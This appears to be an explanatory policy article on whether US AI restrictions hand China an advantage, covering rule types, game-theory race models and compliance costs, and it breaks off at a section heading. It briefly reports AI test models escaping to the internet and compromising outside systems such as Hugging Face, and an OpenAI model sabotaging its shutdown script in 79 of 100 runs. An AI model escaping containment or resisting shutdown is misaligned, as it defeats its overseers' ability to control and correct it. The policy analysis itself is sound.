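# Whether limiting AI at home weakens national security: China's rules, secret military programmes and the race argument

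## Background: who is competing and what a restriction is

A domestic AI restriction is a binding limit that a state puts on the development, release or use of AI within its jurisdiction. Opponents of such limits in the United States make what is called the race argument, that limits weaken national security because rival states, especially China, will keep developing AI while American companies hold back. Whether this argument holds depends on how much a given rule slows a developer, what rivals are building and how much of it they hide, how far ahead the United States is, and how much being ahead matters.

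The dispute has run since at least 2023 and intensified in 2026. In the summer, AI models being tested at OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and Meta reached the internet and broke into outside organisations' systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. In September, the heads of several leading companies called for slower AI development, over President Trump's objections.

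### Models, compute and copying

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the most capable models keep changing, lawmakers need a fixed threshold, and California's legislature chose the amount of computation used in training. The state's SB 53 covers models that serve a wide range of tasks and took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, uses the same number. Training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. An Nvidia H100, a chip often used as a unit for measuring computing power, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at best. At that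 speed, one chip would need about three thousand years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand chips would need a little under four months.

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI, often measured as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Training runs large amounts of data through a model to set its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Inference compute also matters to the security debate, because a country with an excellent model but few chips can run only a few copies at once to serve customers, search for software flaws or help build the next model.

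Money and export law largely decide who has compute. In April, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the Chinese company Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. He attributed Chinese labs' shortage of compute to American controls on chip exports and a lack of capital. But counting chips by country can mislead, because companies rent them across borders. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 to address a loophole through which Chinese developers had rented restricted chips in overseas data centres.

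An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Most of the top American models are closed, meaning that customers send queries to the company's servers and never receive the model itself. Many Chinese companies publish their weights, which Chan explains partly as a bid for adoption, since developers abroad can download and adapt the models for free. A developer cannot recall weights it has published, and later rules in its home country do not apply to copies already running elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in its November update.

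Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability. The copier needs many answers from the original model but no access to its weights. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic disclosed campaigns by Chinese companies that had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models. Experts disagree about how much of Chinese labs' progress such copying explains. Chan told the committee that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs also make real innovations. The ChinaTalk essay argues for a wider term, "drafting", after the cyclist who rides in the leader's slipstream. A lab that trails by a few months can also buy older training data at a fraction of the price, adopt proven efficiency methods, pick up ideas from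 blog posts and gossip, or steal.

### The range of restrictions

American proposals for AI range from paperwork requirements to prison terms. In rough order of strength, they run from rules that leave developers free to build and sell what they like to rules that forbid development.

Disclosure is the mildest restriction. A developer must tell the public or the government what it is doing, but can then go ahead. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up channels for reporting critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

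With testing before release, a government body or an outside evaluator also examines the model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a process for developers to share models with the government before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary, so it is not yet a restriction in the sense defined above. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a mandatory version covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

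Under licensing, a developer may not deploy a model until an authority approves it. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would eventually require such federal approval for advanced systems (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). A power to block is looser, because the developer may go ahead unless the government intervenes. Senate negotiators were drafting such a power in September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

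A cap on research compute limits how much computing capacity a company may use to build its next models, but leaves it free to serve customers with the models it has. It is one way to enforce pacing, which means deliberately keeping frontier AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy existing systems. Some supporters of pacing prefer other restrictions. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei would rather forbid companies from training or deploying models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching gains in safety. He would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.

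A moratorium stops a whole class of development. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, describes two. The first would pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The second would ban, with no end date, systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke either could face up to 20 years in prison. More than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere propose restricting hardware instead. Two of them explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that, for perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make chips that can only run existing ones.

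The order is only approximate. A licensing office that never grants a licence has in effect imposed a moratorium, and a demanding test can delay a model longer than a lenient licence would. Still, the order shows why "regulation" is too broad a word for this debate. Someone who says regulation would hand China the lead may mean a duty to publish a safety report or a ban on training, and evidence about the effects of one is nearly useless for judging the other. A person can also support regulation and oppose a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress for five kinds of binding rule but calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

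The ChinaTalk essay separates limits on what goes into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work, from rules that make companies wait longer before releasing a finished model. Limits on inputs slow the growth of ability inside the American company, whereas a delayed release does not, and it also keeps the newest model away from foreign labs that would have distilled it. Two measures that seem equally strict could therefore have quite different effects on the gap between the most advanced American and Chinese AI. "Regulation" also covers export controls, which restrict American chipmakers in order to slow China, so people who use the race argument against safety rules can consistently support them.

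### Unilateral, conditional and mutual restrictions

Restrictions also differ in whether they depend on what other countries do. A unilateral restriction, such as SB 53, applies whatever China or any other rival does.

The strength or duration of a conditional restriction depends on what rivals do or on the size of the lead. Congress might, for example, cap research compute until Chinese models come within three months of American ones. Companies have made similar promises. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog hostile to Anthropic, the company offered in June 2026 to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blogger complained that Anthropic would never have to keep such a promise.

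A mutual restriction is one that two or more states accept, each in exchange for the others' restraint. According to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has proposed that Washington and Beijing negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that leading AI cannot escape human control. Such an arrangement needs verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping to a limit. So far the two governments have announced only a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. Neither limits anything, and their current status is unclear, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

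Real proposals often mix the types. The Sanders–Casar bill would begin its pause at home without waiting for anyone else, and would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a plan that starts with Anthropic alone giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. The plan then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. The middle step would be mutual among the companies but still one-sided with respect to China.

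### The four states

The United States and China are the two countries at the frontier of AI. Chan places the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six months and the American advantage in computing power at roughly sixteen to one. Chan says the two countries have somewhat different goals, since Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level general AI than about working AI into factories, hospitals and public services. He adds that China's security agencies and its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have long sought to use AI for both attack and defence. The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission.

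Russia and North Korea are far behind in general-purpose models. Amodei, an interested party, calls China the autocracy "with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", and neither of the other two has produced a model that competes at the frontier. They matter to the debate because of their weapons. Russia has been fighting a drone-heavy war in Ukraine since 2022, North Korea builds nuclear warheads and missiles, and both governments disclose little about their military research. A drone that recognises a vehicle does not need a frontier model, so a country's weakness in chatbots is poor evidence about its AI weapons. A secret, or undisclosed, military programme is military AI work whose existence, scale or capability a state hides. A state may hide only some of these, for example by boasting of an AI-guided drone while concealing how many it has or how badly they work.

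### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts sign an open letter that calls on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.
- October 2023: The Biden administration adds to the controls on exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China that it introduced a year earlier.
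- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases a model that appears to rival the best American ones. Nvidia loses almost $600 billion in market value in a day, by the figures of 80,000 Hours.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast records.
- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom of California signs SB 53.
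- December 2025: President Trump orders a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. His administration also agrees to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau and colleagues.
- 20 March 2026: The White House publishes a legislative framework that seeks a "minimally burdensome national standard", in the words that Broadband Breakfast quotes.
- June 2026: Trump signs the executive order on voluntary sharing of models before release.
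- July 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI discloses that models under test compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sanders and Casar unveil their bill. Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Washington, and the AI dialogue and incident mechanism follow. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence endorses steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, by Amodei's account.
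- October 2026: The Berkeley-led group publishes its proposal for a ten-year pause built into chips.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei publishes his second essay and says that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as Diario TI reports.

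## The argument that restrictions hand rivals the advantage

Politicians usually make the race argument in a sentence or two. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. The restriction slows the development of frontier AI at home.
2. Rivals do not slow down, whether they carry on openly or in secret.
3. The slowdown is large enough to cost the country its lead.
4. Losing the lead harms national security more than the restriction helps it.

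If all four premises hold for a given restriction, it weakens national security. If any one fails, so does the argument, though the restriction may still be a bad idea for other reasons. The last premise is a comparison, so showing that China would gain from an American pause does not establish it. The pause might prevent accidents or misuse that would have done the United States more harm.

### Who makes the argument, and what they leave out

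In March 2023, on the day the open letter calling for a six-month pause appeared, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Fox News that a pause could put the United States at a "six months to a year disadvantage". Rounds, the top Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, objected to pausing unless China's Communist Party was "prepared to show evidence that they're going to do the same thing". That condition left room for a mutual pause, although he doubted that anyone could enforce one on an adversary. He did not explain why a six-month pause might set the country back a full year, or what China could do with the time.

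Representative Jay Obernolte of California told Fox News the same day that adversaries "will certainly continue" developing AI, but he did not estimate how much ground the United States would lose. He objected to "arbitrarily halting" development, and three years later he co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to suspend dangerous models. JD Vance, then a senator, was inclined to side with the technologists who urged caution. But in February 2025, as vice president, he warned a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

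In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri quotes that speech and many similar statements from the same year. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, complained that President Biden's executive order on AI had hobbled American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not". OpenAI told the government that state AI laws might undermine national security. Rounds and Obernolte had been arguing against a halt, but OpenAI was arguing against compliance requirements, and it is much harder to show that these would slow development enough to matter. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want fewer requirements.

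Trump reduced the argument to a slogan on 21 September 2026: "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" In a speech at the United Nations soon afterwards, he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). The slogan treats the lead in AI as decisive and assumes the argument's other premises. The article, by a scholar of international relations, disputes the premise that rivals will not slow down. It argues that slower progress at the American frontier would also slow Chinese labs, whatever Beijing wanted, because they rely partly on distilling American models.

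Few of these speakers explain how losing the lead would hurt the United States, but the Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* does. It criticises a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would outlaw building additional AI computing power in the United States. The article argues that frontier models are good at finding flaws in software and that governments should assume they are under permanent cyberattack, so a country that stops building such models gives up a means of defence. It calls this "unilateral disarmament". This is a serious argument against halting AI altogether, but a weaker one against a rule that lets defenders keep the newest models while delaying their general release.

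Other opponents reject even mutual restrictions. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that a treaty would in effect restrict only the United States, because American law would enforce it against American companies while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers could ignore it. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements, and add that China, being behind, gains from anything that slows the leader.

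They want Washington to deny China chips and to go as fast as possible at home, the two policies that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats as the core of racing. Yet they barely consider the risks of speed. They describe an experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and conclude from such behaviour that controlling the spread of the technology is "incredibly important". They note that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote that part of the article. Their conclusion does not address whether haste might make American models harder to control.

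### Two games with different answers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show what must be true for the race argument to hold. Suppose that two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race, with invented numbers for the payoffs. If both restrain them, each state gets 3. If both let them race, each gets 1, because they take risks and neither gains on the other. A state that restrains its developers while the other races gets 0. The result then depends on the payoff to the state that races while its rival holds back.

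| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in an assurance game | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Sacks's "Obviously not" makes sense if AI competition has this structure.

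Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because a hurried developer may lose control of its system. A state that expects its rival to show restraint does better by doing the same, since it gets 3 instead of 2. A state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, since it gets 1 instead of 0. This is called an assurance game, or trust dilemma. If the rival shows restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The two are equal when p is one half, and restraint is better when p is higher. If racing alone is worth x, for any x below 3, the break-even probability is 1/(4 − x). A state needs to be only one-third sure of its rival's restraint when x is 1, but about 91 per cent sure when x is 2.9.

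The risk of an accident determines which game the states are in. If winning alone safely is worth 4 and an accident is worth 0, racing alone has an expected value below 3 once the chance of an accident exceeds one in four. If an accident is worth −4, much worse than losing, that threshold falls to one in eight. Two officials could therefore agree about everything China is doing and still disagree about American restraint, because one of them is more worried about accidents.

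Secret programmes matter mainly in the assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma a state races whatever it believes about its rival, so better intelligence would not change its choice. Detection helps there only if it leads to punishment. A fine or sanction of size F, imposed with probability d, makes racing alone worse than mutual restraint when d × F is greater than 1. In the assurance game the decision depends on p, the probability the state assigns to its rival's restraint, and secrecy lowers p. A state might think it 80 per cent likely that its rival will appear to halt, but suspect that four in ten such halts would conceal a hidden programme. The chance of real restraint is then 48 per cent, just below the break-even point, so the state races, even if its rival has in fact stopped but cannot prove it. Someone who objects to restraint mainly because China might cheat in secret has therefore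 partly conceded that mutual restraint would be worth having if it could be verified.

In both games, a state that is certain its rival will race should race too, which makes a unilateral restriction look like a mistake. That changes if mutual racing is worse than being left behind, for example if its payoff is −1 instead of 1. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues explore this possibility in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). They are replying to critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, which had written that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and vary the size of the lead, the value of winning, the cost of catastrophe and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

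Both states race when they are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, each pauses without needing a promise from the other. The assurance game lies between these two cases. Roussel and colleagues also find a fourth case, in which the leader pauses out of self-interest while the state behind it races to catch up. This case counts most against the race argument, because the leader is right to hold back even though its rival keeps going. But a state that "pauses" in this model gives up some speed for safety and can still win, so its choice resembles a strict safety rule more than a ban. Roussel and colleagues also concede that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on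 superintelligence.

### How rivalry erodes caution

In the games above, the danger of haste is an assumption. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how competition could produce that danger. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. When e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

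The table gives the probability of disaster that follows from their formulas when µ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Greater enmity between teams increases the danger in this model. Adding teams does too, except that with private information and a high µ it can reduce the danger, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win. More surprisingly, knowing about capabilities can also increase the danger. A leader that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut safety, while a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has little reason to think that a small cut will decide the race.

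When every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.5 ahead accepts an even chance of disaster, and a leader that is 1 ahead takes no risk. This gives some support to people who want a large American lead for safety reasons. If real developers behaved this way, chip controls that held China back would make the leader more careful, and American rules that let China catch up would make it less careful. But the leader in the model can use its lead only to increase safety, while a real company could use it to make more profit. The model also has no government that can require a minimum level of safety.

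Teams in the model also move only once, so none can watch a rival and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make this point in *Racing to Ruin* and build a model in which watching matters. Two equally advanced firms progress at the same speed until each decides, irreversibly, to stop. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress equals the risk of disaster. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and no longer find it worthwhile to continue alone.

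This reasoning is weaker when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, racing for ever can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone, and disaster is then certain. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster when each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, even if both are rational. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make the outcome worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

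Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it usually reduces it. These results are compatible because they concern different information. A state that knows how capable its rival is can be tempted to cut corners, but if it knows the rival has stopped, it can stop too. Ideally, an inspection system would show whether a state was keeping to a limit while revealing little about how good its models were.

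Fudenberg and Koh write about firms and mention the United States and China only in a footnote. The firms they describe also start level and can observe each other equally well. An American law is public the day it passes, but Washington might need much longer to confirm a halt in China, so the United States would bear more of the risk of stopping first.

### Whether speed buys lasting security

Abiri accepts national security as the test and argues that deregulation fails it. He opposes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed does more for security than removing any risk through oversight would. He disputes the three assumptions he says this belief depends on: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that oversight slows developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than lightly governed deployment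 takes away.

Abiri argues that an American lead in AI would be short-lived because advances spread within months through cheaper training, published models, leaks and researchers who change jobs. He cites a popular chatbot ranking in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent between January 2024 and February 2025. He concludes that the United States would be accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit, and that adversaries would soon have the same dangerous capabilities.

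His evidence that oversight need not slow developers comes largely from other industries. For example, British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision won authorisation 40 per cent faster, and California's rules on zero-emission cars helped create Tesla. He concedes that bad rules do harm. According to figures he cites, the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

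These examples are relevant to disclosure, testing and perhaps licensing requirements, but they have little bearing on a moratorium or a cap on research compute, which are meant to slow developers down.

Abiri's point about short leads can also support a premise of the race argument. If fast copying keeps the American lead to a few months, a rule that delays American developers by a few months could erase it. An advance can be useful even if rivals soon copy it, because a country that keeps advancing can stay several months ahead for years. Chan still placed the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind in April 2026, over a year after the near-tie in Abiri's figures. Abiri allows that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, and someone who expects AI to speed up AI research may believe it would.

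Dodge and Hochberg reply differently, arguing that the lasting American advantage is in chips and chipmaking tools. They cite estimates that this advantage will take five to ten years to halve. Their argument answers Abiri on whether a lead can last, but it weakens the case against many safety rules. A requirement to test models before release does not reduce the chip advantage, and people who cite that advantage to oppose the requirement need to explain how it would.

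### When the prize is decisive

The most dramatic version of the race argument concerns superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Supporters say that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that states understand the stakes and act rationally to survive. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

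Katzke and Futerman's first reason against racing is the risk of war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have grounds to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeded. The racing state could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was happening, but people who argue for racing assume that they do. It could try to keep the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work given the size of the data centres. Rivals might also hold off because they believed they could win, but then the race would be close and nobody could count on winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

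Katzke and Futerman also argue that an advantage can be decisive only if capability jumps faster than rivals can copy it, which would leave engineers very little time to learn how to control the system. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could destroy the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

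They conclude from these dangers that the race is an assurance game. In their numerical example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is better than one in nine, whereas the threshold in the example above was one in two. They therefore believe that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

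Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational state would race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, an outcome Washington considers equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival would take the 10 per cent risk. Katzke and Futerman argue that the 20 per cent can fall, because China has the same reasons to fear a race and is less likely to build superintelligence if it can see that Washington is holding back.

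*The Manhattan Trap* does not refute the ordinary race argument, and Katzke and Futerman do not claim that it does. If military AI improves gradually, no single project gives its owner a decisive advantage, and rivals have less reason to attack it. Katzke and Futerman think general AI arms control is unlikely to succeed, because inspectors could hardly tell military uses from civilian ones, and they say the United States can seek a broad technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their conclusion applies much more directly to a ban on superintelligence than to rules for today's models or for drones.

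Even a very large danger from superintelligence may not persuade competitors to hold back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they race no matter how terrible the possible disaster is, because everyone would suffer it and nobody wants to come second. This reasoning is strongest when a state expects its rival to go ahead regardless, because its own restraint would then do little to prevent the disaster.

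Leaders' beliefs about the danger therefore matter as much as the danger itself. The Conversation notes that Trump may dismiss the worst-case scenarios as a "hoax". A president who sees little risk of an accident will treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, and a Chinese leader who knows this has a reason to race even if he fears superintelligence himself.

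## How much different restrictions would slow American developers

The race argument assumes that restrictions slow the development of frontier AI at home. The rules now in force in the United States barely do so, since none of them makes a company wait for permission to train or release a model. A ban on new computing capacity obviously would slow development. Most of the serious disagreement is about cases between these two, such as testing periods, audits and having to comply with several states' laws at once.

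### What American rules require

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company can therefore publish the report on the same day as the model. It can also include the report in its system card, a technical document that leading developers already publish with new models.

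Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also follow the safety frameworks they publish, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The state can also fine a large company for breaking its own framework, and this is the only way the law might delay a release. A company that has promised not to deploy a model above some level of danger would break the law by deploying it. But the company writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that wants to release models quickly therefore has a reason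 to promise little.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but stricter in places. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They must also file an ownership statement before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the regulator's costs (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). These requirements amount to registration rather than licensing. Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits from the final version (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

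Illinois then adopted SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), audits start in January 2028, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under President Trump's voluntary scheme of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are good enough at hacking to be covered. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The public could wait longer than the 30 days that news reports often give, because the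 partners may get the model first. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing.

An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump cancelled the signing of that draft hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Sheehan, *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, 2026).

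The White House accord of September 2026, which Amodei says endorses using outside evaluators, is also voluntary. A company can legally decline to join either scheme, although one that sells to the government may hesitate to do so.

### What compliance costs

The blogger Scott Alexander has made the most explicit estimate of what such rules cost. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), he calculated that safety rules would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model.

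He started with two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, and put their annual budgets at $5 million and $15 million. A large company pays higher salaries, so he allowed it $25 million for the same work. He expected GPT-6, then OpenAI's next major model, to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the testing would cost at most 0.1 per cent of that. People who worked at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times as high, or 1 per cent. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for outside audits and chips that report their location, the measures he expected safety campaigners to seek next.

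Alexander says the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. If the same training run costs 2 per cent more, a fixed budget buys about 9.8 times as much as China has (10 ÷ 1.02).

Nearly every input is a guess. The nonprofits' budgets and the cost of training GPT-6 are his own estimates, the tenfold correction comes from unnamed employees, and he admits that he does not know the details of the later measures. The training cost matters most. If it were $2.5 billion, the same $25 million of testing would be 1 per cent of that cost, and the employees' correction would raise the share to 10 per cent.

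Alexander allows for an error of that size, and for ten such burdens at once. He estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, his figures convert into days as follows.

| Added cost of training | A tenfold advantage becomes | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9-fold | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% | 9.8-fold | 3 to 6 days |
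| 10% | 9.1-fold | 15 to 30 days |
| Ten burdens of 10% each | 3.9-fold | 5 to 10 months |

No restriction now in force would slow developers nearly as much as the one in the last row. But a delay of that size would use up most or all of a six-month lead, so an opponent can accept that SB 53 causes little delay and still object to it as the first of many restrictions.

Alexander doubts that safety rules have a negative effect at all. SB 53, for instance, makes large companies describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and a stolen model would set the United States back by far more than a few days. But the law sets no minimum standard of protection, so this benefit depends on what companies choose to write and then do. He also argues that a modest rule might prevent an accident that would lead a frightened Congress to pass much harsher rules.

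### What delay costs

A percentage of training cost is a poor measure of delay, because a company cannot always make up lost time by spending more. If a 30-day testing period stopped all work at an American developer, it would use up a sixth of a six-month lead, and the 90 days in the May draft would use up half.

Under the June order, while the government tests a finished model, the developer can use it internally and train the next one. The developer loses a month of sales and customer feedback. If every American model comes out 30 days late, customers stay 30 days behind where they would have been. But a rule that slowed research by 10 per cent would put developers about 36 days behind after one year and 73 after two. Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a new model to build its successors would therefore slow progress more than an equally long wait before release.

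Companies seem to mind waiting. Some in the industry lobbied to cut the access period to two weeks, and the law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. This is decent evidence that delay hurts companies commercially, but it doesn't show how much delay would slow frontier AI development. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, adds that Chinese companies largely caught up with American ones under much heavier testing rules.

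Delay could do more damage if tests had no deadline. The order limits the government to 30 days, but a licensing office with too few engineers might take six months to review a model that poses no unusual danger. Any estimate of how much mandatory testing would slow developers therefore needs an assumption about how well the government would run it, and Alexander's estimate does not include one.

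### What differing state laws cost

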